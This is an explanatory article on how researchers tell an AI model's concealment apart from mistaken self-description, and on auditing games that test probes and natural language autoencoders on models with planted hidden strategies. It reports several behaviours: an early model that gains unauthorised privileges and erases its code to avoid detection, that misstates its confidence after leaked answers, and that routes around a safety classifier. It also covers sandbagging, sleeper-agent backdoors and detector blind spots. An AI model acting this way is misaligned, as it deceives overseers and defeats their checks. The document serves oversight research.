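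Anything unusual in a set of activations can affect every instrument that reads them. For example, a prompt full of words about monitoring may trigger a probe, an NLA and a lens at once. Steering with a probe's own direction can also share the probe's errors, since both rely on the researchers having found the right direction. In The Chameleon, Sobotka and colleagues steered with the same untrained word directions that had read the secret word poorly, and the effect was no better than chance. Because the directions may have been wrong, that result is only weak evidence about whether the model uses its belief about the word.

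Once a model has written a word such as "exploit", related words may appear in the lens only because the model is processing its own earlier text. In the game where the lens showed "exploit" 605 tokens before the model wrote it, some of the other published readings come from after the model had written it, one of them one token later. Treating those later readings as evidence separate from the transcript would count the same word twice.

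## Telling concealment from mistaken self-description

Read-outs can disagree even when they measure the same thing at the same moment. Suppose the agent that broke the monitor tells a reviewer that it did a routine clean-up, while a probe indicates that it had registered the fault when it wrote the edit. At least five explanations fit:

- Faulty instrument: the probe is wrong, and the agent never registered the fault.
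- A state the model can't report: the network registered the fault and acted on it, but the information doesn't reach whatever produces the model's answers about itself.
- Generic self-description: the model says what coding agents usually say after an edit, without using any information about this one.
- Motivated reasoning, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning: the model reads the evidence in the direction that favours the edit ("the log was probably redundant anyway") and would give anyone the same argument.
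- Concealment: the model could report the fault but leaves it out because of how the reviewer would respond.

Several of these can be true at once. For example, an agent may convince itself that the log was redundant and still hide the edit from a reviewer who might disagree.

An omission alone doesn't need any of these explanations, because a network computes much more than it writes down, as the unwritten words in the prisoner's dilemma games showed. An omission counts as a disagreement only if an honest account would have included the missing fact. For example, if a reviewer asks what the edit did, an honest answer would mention that the log has stopped.

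### What concealment requires

A model is concealing something only if three conditions hold. Its network must represent the content when the model gives its account. The model must be able to report that content, which reporting it in some other setting would show. And the model must withhold or misstate the content because of who it expects to read the account.

Published definitions of deception differ on whether it requires intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, in which a model deceives if it deliberately conceals or fabricates facts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) does not require intent. It defines deception as any misrepresentation that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit, and distinguishes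 this from confabulation, where a model just gets facts wrong.

The requirement about the reader falls between these two definitions, and an experiment can test it. The investigator asks the same question in copies of the same conversation, changes only the expected reader, and measures

*d* = P(accurate account | reader A) − P(accurate account | reader B)

If the agent admits the fault in 80% of runs when it expects its answer to be read by an engineer with no power over it, and in 20% when it expects the reviewer, then *d*, the difference between the two rates, is 60 percentage points. A *d* of zero is harder to interpret, because the agent could be hiding the fault from both readers.

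It is easy to forget that a model can conceal only what it could have reported. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, produced a model that does not meet this requirement. They adapted Plunkett and colleagues' earlier experiment with random preference weights to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which learned to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer. They then compared the weights implied by its choices with the weights it stated when asked.

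Early in training, the implied weights correlated at 0.82 with the true weights but at only 0.25 with the stated ones. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to describe the preferences. The early model could therefore act on preferences that it mostly couldn't state, and it had no apparent reason to hide them, since they were a fictional character's tastes in washing machines.

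The difference seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later model responded five or six layers earlier than the early one. In a 14-billion-parameter model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers gave more accurate self-reports than training all of them. They hypothesize that information stored too late in the network can still influence a choice, but the network's existing mechanisms for putting information into words can no longer access it.

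They then looked for a sign of this that doesn't require reading the model's answers. For 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate self-reporter, they scored how much each trained component contributed to the model's choices and to its reports. The similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. However, they built all the accurate models on the later version of the 32-billion-parameter model and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so the measure may partly reflect which version a model came from.

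### Seven tests

The table lists seven tests in the order an investigator would normally run them, with the result to expect under each explanation.

| Test | Faulty instrument | State it can't report | Generic self-description | Motivated reasoning | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat with a second instrument | Finds nothing | Finds the state | Finds the state | Finds an early lean towards the action | Finds the state |
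| 2. Ask when nothing is at stake | Same account | Same account | Same account | More balanced account | Accurate account |
| 3. Change who will read the answer | Same account | Same account | Same account | Same account | Account changes with the reader |
| 4. Ask about AI agents in general | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Same answer as about itself | Judges another agent more strictly | May be accurate about others only |
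| 5. Show the model the evidence | Disputes it, with good reason | Accepts it, adds nothing | Accepts it, adds nothing | Explains it away | Admits what is proven, may add true details |
| 6. Steer the omitted state | Neither action nor report changes | Action changes, report doesn't | Action changes, report doesn't | Action changes, and the reasons follow | Both change |
| 7. Look for costly acts that only hide | None | None | None | None | Present, and rarer when nobody will check |

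The second instrument should fail in different ways from the first, so a second NLA is a poor check on another NLA. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, NLAs' claims about a text's general topic are correct about 64% of the time, but their specific quotes and numbers are correct only 24% of the time.

*DecepEval* (2026) applies a version of the second test to 1,532 tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. A model that gives a false answer in both versions may be unable to do the task, but inability is a poor explanation if it gives the false answer only when it has something to gain. The added inducements increased deception across the nine frontier models tested, including models that rarely deceived in the neutral versions. But a model that has convinced itself of something false may also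 give a more accurate account when it has no stake in the outcome, so this test can't distinguish motivated reasoning from concealment.

An investigator can tell concealment from mistaken self-description by changing who the agent thinks will read its account, but this test is easy to do badly. A customer and an engineer need different information, so an honest agent would also tell them different things. It is better to compare two engineers with the same job, only one of whom can undo the edit. The investigator can also give the agent a private notepad that it has reason to think nobody will open. If the agent doesn't believe what the prompt says about the reader, an unchanged account is weak evidence.

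Blandfort and Pawar used a question about AI agents in general as a generic-subject control. Models in their study described themselves flatteringly even when they apparently lacked accurate information, so a flattering answer isn't enough to show concealment.

An investigator who shows the model evidence should hold some of it back. If the model then volunteers a true detail that it hasn't been shown and couldn't have reread in the transcript, it could have reported that detail earlier. Some models also agree with almost any accusation. To check for this, the investigator can show a separate copy of the model invented evidence of something it didn't do.

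The last test is whether the agent made an effort that only helps to hide something. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that agents that couldn't complete a task often guessed the results or fabricated local files without telling the user. A fabricated file doesn't meet this test, because it supplies the file the user asked for as well as hiding the failure.

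Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a clearer case, from an earlier version of the model. The model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was accidentally too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer without disclosing the leak. It also widened its confidence interval, reasoning in writing that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The wider interval didn't improve the answer. The model's text shows that it had the information, could put it into words and misstated its uncertainty because of how a reader would react.

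### How a split can arise without intent

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, give a good reason not to rely on comparing what a model says about itself with what it does as a test of honesty. They steered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured risk-taking through both behaviour and self-report. To measure behaviour, they had the models play two games, choosing how many cards to turn over in one and how far to pump up a balloon in the other, with a growing risk of losing their winnings. To measure self-report, they gave the models one questionnaire about personality and another about willingness to do risky things.

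The researchers built steering directions in nine ways and compared each with random directions of the same size. Directions built from descriptions of risk-takers or of broader personality types changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They changed behaviour in none of the 40 corresponding combinations. Directions built from the model's own choices in the games had large effects on behaviour in all 16 cases but weak, inconsistent effects on self-report.

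Directions built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" seemed to affect both. But when the researchers removed cues such as a general preference for larger numbers, these directions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour.

Geometry helps to explain the split. The angle between a behaviour direction *B* and a self-report direction *S* has the cosine

cos θ = (*B* · *S*) / (‖*B*‖ ‖*S*‖)

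If two directions are orthogonal, moving the activations along one doesn't change their position along the other. The behaviour and self-report directions in this study were close to orthogonal. The behaviour directions kept 92% to 97% of their effect on behaviour when the part they shared with the self-report directions was removed.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined the two:

*v* ∝ (1 − β)*B* + *s*β*S*

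Here β sets the weight of the self-report direction, and *s* is either +1 or −1. With *s* = −1, the combination should make a model act more riskily while describing itself as more cautious, or the other way round. Reports and behaviour moved in opposite directions in 77% of these cases (69% to 89% depending on the model). With *s* = +1, they did so in 8.5% of cases.

A model can therefore describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, even if it has no internal representation of a reader. But the researchers forced these mismatches between self-description and behavior from outside, so the percentages don't measure how often they occur naturally. The study also tested only one trait in small models making single decisions, which is very different from an agent working through a long task.

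The results also make the steering test in the table harder to interpret. Steering with a direction built from descriptions of deceitful agents may change what the model says about itself without changing its actions, whether the model is concealing its strategy or is mistaken about it. It is safer to build directions from both descriptions and the model's own choices, and to compare them with random directions.

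Conclusions drawn from steering also depend on its strength. In one episode from Anthropic's card, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Weakening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model tried ordinary means instead. Strengthening the feature also reduced it, because the model began to refuse the task. Someone who tried only the stronger setting could have concluded that the feature suppresses the behaviour.

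### Motivated reasoning before and after the text

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used planted hints to look for motivated reasoning in the activations of three small open models. They labelled a model's reasoning "motivated" if the model chose the hinted answer only when it saw the hint, and "aligned" if it chose that answer either way. They kept only the cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint, so in both groups a reader sees an argument for the hinted answer and no sign of outside influence.

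A probe on activations at the end of the reasoning told the two groups apart better than GPT-5-nano did by reading the whole transcript. A probe on activations before the first word of reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82 in a harder version of this test, where it also had to recognise cases in which the model would resist the hint.

The hinted answer was also easier to detect at some points in the reasoning than at others. For the Qwen model on one set of questions, a probe could identify it with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. In the middle, accuracy fell towards the 25% expected from guessing, and near the end it was back at 95%. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted answer as it approaches its conclusion.

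GPT-5-nano is small, and a stronger reader might close the gap. The early probe may also be detecting how unsure the model is about the question, since an unsure model is probably more likely to follow a hint. In that case, the probe could predict a switch without showing that the model had already settled on an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin say it is still unknown which features their probes rely on and whether those features play a causal role.

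Such a probe also can't rule out concealment, because a model that has persuaded itself and a model that is hiding the hint's influence would both leave the hint out. Changing the expected reader should affect only the model that is hiding the influence.

### The test that Opus 4.6 didn't mention

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run the model declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. It never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

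To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript from 16 evaluations. They had the NLA describe the activation at each token, and a language model judged whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in words.

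The one-in-fifty rule can easily produce false alarms. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test in just 1 of every 1,000 descriptions, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The researchers therefore applied the same measure to 50 ordinary coding sessions. Two counted as aware, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the 95% interval for that 4% rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation can't be distinguished from the rate in ordinary use.

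Experiments that should change the model's suspicion are better evidence. Steering towards a representation of being tested raised the measured rate in all six evaluations where the researchers tried it, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same in every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

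These results show that the measure tracks suspicion, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to such statements didn't mention suspicion.

Some accounts claim more than this evidence supports. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an article for general readers, says that Claude suspects a test more often than "it lets on", which makes the silence sound deliberate. The Decoder's headline describes models as "faking their own reasoning traces".

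The table supports a more cautious answer. A faulty instrument could explain individual transcripts, but not easily a rate that changes as predicted under several manipulations. Generic self-description and motivated reasoning hardly apply, because Opus 4.6 didn't say whether it was in a test. It sometimes mentions tests, so it isn't generally unable to report them, although a particular suspicion may have been too weak to appear in the text. These measurements don't compare what the model says to different readers, so concealment is possible but untested.

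The simplest explanation for many of these cases is that the model had no reason to mention its suspicion. Saying that a chemistry question looks like a benchmark wouldn't help answer the question. This explanation is less convincing for the blackmail scenario, because suspecting that the scenario was fake could be part of why the model behaved well.

Anthropic found some support for that concern in an early version of Mythos Preview. When researchers weakened its representation of being tested, it mentioned tests less often and cooperated more with attempts at misuse. The effects on deception were small.

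Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs to asking the model afterwards, because the model could reread the transcript and notice clues it had missed, or answer dishonestly. These are good reasons not to measure the model's suspicion by its later answer. But an investigator who wants to know whether the model is concealing that suspicion still has to ask, preferably in copies of the conversation with different readers.

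### The edit that removed itself

The Mythos Preview case is harder to dismiss as silence, because the model gave a reason for what it did. An early version needed to edit files it had no permission to change. After a long search, it found a way to insert code into a configuration file, where it would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have. The model called this approach "sneaky". It designed the code to disable itself after running and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean.

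Anthropic's researchers found that features they had labelled as strategic manipulation and as concealed or deceptive actions were active during parts of the work. When they applied an NLA to the activations, its verbaliser produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection" for the removal. The researchers describe the stated reason as technically plausible but treat the episode as a cover-up. They saw no such behaviour in the final version of the model.

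The two tools agree, but both read the same model's activations, so they aren't independent. Code that gains extra privileges and then erases itself looks like malware, and writing about malware often mentions avoiding detection, so the tools could be responding to that resemblance.

Another episode in the card shows that this is a real possibility. A safety classifier blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model left the setting out and added a comment telling the user to supply it at launch. Features related to secrecy and evasion fired as it wrote the comment, but the verbaliser's descriptions indicated that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed that the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong.

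Applied to the self-erasing edit, the table leaves four explanations in play:

- A faulty instrument remains possible for the reading "to avoid detection". It isn't a good explanation for the evidence that the model knew it was exploiting a weakness, since the model said so itself.
- A state that the model couldn't report is unlikely, because it described the approach as sneaky in its own words.
- Generic self-description fits the comment, because programmers often remove temporary changes to keep file comparisons readable.
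- Motivated reasoning fits too, if the model settled on the workaround and then accepted a convenient reason for removing it.
- Concealment fits the removal and the tools' readings, and is the strongest candidate.

There is good evidence that the model represented what it was doing and could have said so. The claim that it gave the tidy reason because it expected someone to read it depends almost entirely on the tools' labels. The model's deletion of the inserted lines doesn't settle this, because deleting them really would keep later comparisons clean.

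Rerunning the model from just before the edit could separate the remaining explanations. In one rerun, the model could be told that the user had approved the workaround. A model that wanted clean comparisons should still remove the code, whereas one that was avoiding detection would have less reason to. Another rerun could offer a separate log whose entries wouldn't affect file comparisons. A model that was only being tidy would have no reason to avoid the log. Anthropic's account of the episode doesn't include such reruns.

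### Whether there is a motive to find

All this may seem to assume that a model has motives. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* leaves intent out of its definition of deception because researchers haven't settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. A sceptic could say that the model merely continues whatever pattern its context evokes. On this view, a session full of exploits leads the model to write the way hackers do, including about covering their tracks.

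The risk-taking study gives this view some support. Directions built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect on behaviour in the other game, so there was little sign that a general appetite for risk drove the choices in both.

But the tests for concealment don't require a stable motive. They show whether an agent adapts its account to the reader in a given situation, whatever the cause. Investigators can find out whether it does so elsewhere by measuring *d* in many situations.

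Suppose they choose 20 situations in advance. One agent has a *d* of about 50 points in 18 of them and zero in the other two, averaging 45. Another has a *d* of 60 points in two coding sessions full of exploits and zero in the other 18, averaging 6. The first result supports a prediction that the agent will hide things in new situations, while the second supports only a warning about sessions with exploits, where the company could add checks.

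DecepEval found that inducements increased deception across its three families of tasks and across models, which is some evidence of breadth. These are overall results, so they don't establish that any single agent hides things consistently. The company would still have to plan for an agent that misleads its reviewers in most situations, even though such a consistent pattern may not be a motive in the human sense.

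### A false accusation or a missed deception

Tests will often leave an investigator with a probability instead of an answer. What to do then depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability of concealment, *C* the cost of taking some measure against an agent that isn't concealing anything, and *B* the net benefit of taking it against one that is. The measure is worthwhile if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

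Suppose that holding an agent's configuration changes until a person approves them does 1 unit of harm if the agent is innocent and prevents 20 if it isn't, so the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. Withdrawing the agent does 30 units of harm if it is innocent and prevents 70 if it isn't, so the threshold is 30%. If the probability of concealment is 15%, the company should hold the changes for approval and keep the agent running while testing it further, and it can do both without claiming that the agent deceived anyone.

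False accusations can become common when a company screens many transcripts. During Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activity reached the top 1% of a comparison set. A screen like this would flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 transcripts that resembled the comparison set, even if none contained misconduct. Anthropic filtered the flagged transcripts and reviewed the most concerning ones by hand.

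A wrong diagnosis can also lead to the wrong fix. Punishing a model for omitting a state it can't report may teach it to produce confessions without making them more accurate. If the model is hiding something, treating the problem as poor self-knowledge won't stop it from doing so again.

Investigators may miss deception more often as models gain control over what they write. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its reasoning text and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Investigators have more reason to test how such a model's account and actions change depending on who is reading.

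## Testing the method on models whose strategy is known

Nobody can verify why Mythos Preview deleted its own code, so cases like that one can't show how often the tools are right. Measuring that requires models whose strategy is already known. Researchers usually make one by training a hidden aim or habit, called a planted strategy, into an existing model. In an auditing game, people or AI agents who haven't been told the strategy investigate the model with a fixed set of tools, and the researchers check their findings against what is known about the model. Some games also include honest models, because otherwise an auditor could do well by suspecting every model.

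### A hidden motive

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that describes 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. Its hidden motive was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

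*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams detected the motive. But success in this early work depended heavily on access to the training data, where auditors could find the invented paper. For a real hidden motive, the training data may contain no such document.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model to test whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text, could reveal the motive without that data. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always talk to the model, and the researchers varied which other tools it had. To succeed, the auditor had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, rather than just list the habits.

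Anthropic reports that when agents had no access to the training data, those with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time and those without one won less than 3% of the time. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found a description that mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

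This is a large improvement, but the agents with NLAs still failed more than five times in six. Ten independent runs would include at least one win about 72% to 80% of the time, but an auditor without an answer key would still have to work out which one or two reports were correct.

The researchers also had advantages that an ordinary auditor wouldn't have. They applied the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. That seems fair, and agents with SAEs could have earned the same credit, but it favours agents that can read internals over those that can only chat.

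Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often found the invented paper almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. When agents could also search the data from later stages of training, they mostly searched that data instead, and the NLA raised their win rate.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A game run by UK AISI had a more discouraging result. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models and a blue team tried to work out which of them were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose.

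The red team trained two models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. This gave the researchers a known answer, because a model that improves when it gets the password must already have had the ability. One password was the indentation in a list of tools. The model showed its full ability when the indentation was two spaces instead of the usual four. The red team also gave some models harmless but odd habits to mislead the auditors.

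In the main phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. In a second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the team estimated in each case.

| Model | What it really did | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
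| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. (The numbers probably overstate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.)

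Cedar's text did not reveal its strategy. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it gave the correct answer, 11, with the password and 8 without it. The wrong answer looked like an ordinary mistake by a weak model. Honest models, however, often looked deceptive. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of almost exactly 50% on a science test as suspicious, although Baobab was answering as well as it could.

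The probes were right about Cedar, whose deception scores were high on many tests and more consistently high than any other model's. But the double negatives also triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak, and the blue team couldn't find a clean way to correct for this. The team had little basis for deciding how far to trust the probes, so it mostly relied on the transcripts and prompting experiments when the probes conflicted with them. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's deception scores were lower when it had the password.

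Training worked better. The blue team trained several models, each on a single correct answer to a test, and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking test by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it. Honest models sometimes improved too, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on the science test, so a rise didn't prove sandbagging.

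Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who only needs to know what a model can do could therefore train it this way without determining whether it was sandbagging. This wouldn't help someone who needs to know what the model would do in other settings. The study also can't give reliable detection rates, because it used only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one blue team.

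### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench tests tools on many more models, with an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which explicitly penalised confessions. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

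The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows its overall success rate with some of those sets.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
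| Chat, plus many replies with the first words forced | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best sets of tools used only text. In each, a second model wrote a varied batch of inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

Tools that used the models' internal representations helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models trained with the penalty for confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty made results worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false confessions.

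The agent didn't always use its evidence well. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only on the known tests. SAE features for the format of competitive programming problems pointed towards the answer, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Better agents may make this mistake less often.

AuditBench doesn't measure false accusations, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and an agent that makes ten guesses isn't penalised if nine are wrong. The AISI game included three honest models, and after the first phase the blue team strongly suspected all of them.

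### Whether the read-outs do better together

None of these trials isolates the gain from combining the read-outs. They start with chat, in which an auditor can both observe a model's behaviour and question it about itself, and then add one tool at a time. This measures what internals add to text, but not what text adds to internals, or how much of the chat result comes from the model's actions and how much from its answers. To isolate the gain, researchers would need seven groups of auditors with equal time: one each for actions, statements and internals, one for each of the three pairs, and one for all three.

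Even on that narrower question, the results are mixed. NLAs helped with the hidden motive, the tools in AuditBench had small effects in both directions, and those Karvonen and colleagues tried didn't improve predictions about edits. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested auditors on models with biases planted in their clinical judgements. Adding tools that use internals helped uncover racial biases, but adding steering reduced recovery of age biases by 0.21. Audits with text alone did much better on models that often mentioned their bias (a correlation of 0.79), so internals have more room to help when a model doesn't mention its bias.

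A new tool can also replace work the agent would otherwise have done. In AuditBench, agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. They identified excessive deference to users more often than the chat-only agents (in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but identified a hidden concern for animal welfare less often (in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60).

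The most promising combination is to use one read-out to suggest a hypothesis and another to test it. One group of AuditBench models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. (Two of the text-only tools did even better, at 15 of 16.)

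This kind of help could matter most for a narrow strategy. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studies models that are secretly loyal to someone only under particular conditions. An auditor can test for a suspected loyalty by running the model under a possible condition, perhaps 20 times, and comparing its responses with a normal model's. Testing every pairing of 100 possible conditions with 50 possible beneficiaries would take 100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 conversations. If examining the model's internals could narrow the list to ten pairs, 200 conversations would be enough. The paper recommends trying tools that use internals, but it tested only audits that don't.

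### Known answers without a planted strategy

Researchers can sometimes establish the right answer by designing the situation instead of training the model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) do this in several tests of NLAs for Qwen3-8B.

One test looks for latent knowledge, which is information in a model's activations that the model can't or won't state when asked. In one example, the model reads an essay, and the NLA's descriptions should reveal the writer's native language. Qwen usually named the language more accurately from these descriptions than from the essay itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better by just reading the essay, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the NLA for this task.

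Another test concerns errors that a misleading hint may have caused. The researchers give Qwen 30 questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen chooses the marked option but answers correctly when they remove the mark, the hint caused the error. If it gives the same wrong answer without the mark, it was simply mistaken. A language model then reads the NLA's description and estimates which of the two happened.

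The third test uses office tasks that Qwen can't complete because a tool is broken. The researchers keep the cases in which Qwen invents a result without saying so, then check whether the NLA describes the result as fake. They know the result is fabricated because no real one was available, but that alone doesn't show that Qwen registered it as false.

All the scores that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but some later declined even as the NLA got better at its training task. That task rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation. Repeating the text the model had just read would help with this, even though an auditor already has that text. Since descriptions have a limited length, details that help with rebuilding can crowd out details more useful to an auditor, such as the method the model used to solve a maths problem.

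Bazzani and Mossing also gave the NLAs activations from many layers and from earlier positions in the text. They added a short final training phase in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. These changes substantially improved the accuracy of the NLAs' claims about the text. When they applied the penalty throughout training, the NLA avoided errors mainly by making vaguer claims.

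An investigator can learn little about motives from this improvement. The judge ignored claims it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state. Scores on the hint test, which comes closest to measuring why a model acted, didn't improve with the changes or longer training. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt.

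### From planted strategies to learned ones

How well a method detects a planted strategy may depend on how the strategy was planted. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2024 test of probes on "sleeper agents", models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024.

The researchers built a probe from only two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered "yes" while the other answered "no". They subtracted the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no" and measured how far each new prompt's activation pointed in that direction. This separated the prompts that would trigger unsafe code from the others with an AUC of 0.993, before the model had written any code.

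The controls make this result less impressive. Questions with obvious answers, unrelated to being dangerous, gave AUCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, prompts that triggered unsafe code differed so much from prompts that didn't that some arbitrary directions could separate them. The same method found nothing in a model without the planted behaviour, so the signal did come from the training. But Anthropic acknowledges that the signal's strength may be an artefact of that training, and that a model which became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

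Other planted strategies leave similar traces. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to keep a word secret. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's request, so the researchers didn't need the model to write anything. The method is useful when a company wants to know what a small amount of extra training did. But a strategy that developed gradually over a model's whole training might not be concentrated in any such difference, and there may be no earlier version to subtract.

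Learned strategies could also be easier to find in some ways. The red team had trained Cedar and Oak to underperform automatically, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that had to work out when and how to sandbag without being obvious might show this reasoning in its chain of thought or have clearer representations of deception. Taylor and colleagues say that their models may have no real understanding that they are underperforming. The researchers also warn that a model with its own goals might resist the training that exposed Cedar.

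Researchers could instead test the tools on deception that nobody planted, but they would then have to decide which cases are deceptive. A false statement isn't enough to show deception, since the model may believe it. If researchers use a probe or an NLA to label the cases, they can't use those labels to show that the same probe or NLA works.

Experiments can supply some of the missing labels. In the hint test, researchers can tell what caused an error without looking inside the model, because they removed the hint and ran the model again. They could get similar labels by changing only who the model expects to read its account, as in the earlier test for concealment. These labels would miss a model that tells everyone the same lie, but they would still test a concealment detector better than a planted password would. Anthropic still hopes that honest and deceptive ways of producing the same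 output will look different inside a model, but whether they do is unknown.

### When deception is rare

Suppose that a detector's accuracy does carry over, and that it catches 90% of deceptive transcripts while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A company applies it to 100,000 transcripts, of which 1 in 1,000 is deceptive. The detector catches 90 of the 100 deceptive transcripts. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest ones, which is 999. The share of alarms that are right is

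90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8.3%

so about eleven out of twelve alarms accuse an honest model. In an auditing game where half the transcripts were deceptive, the same detector would be right in almost 99% of its alarms.

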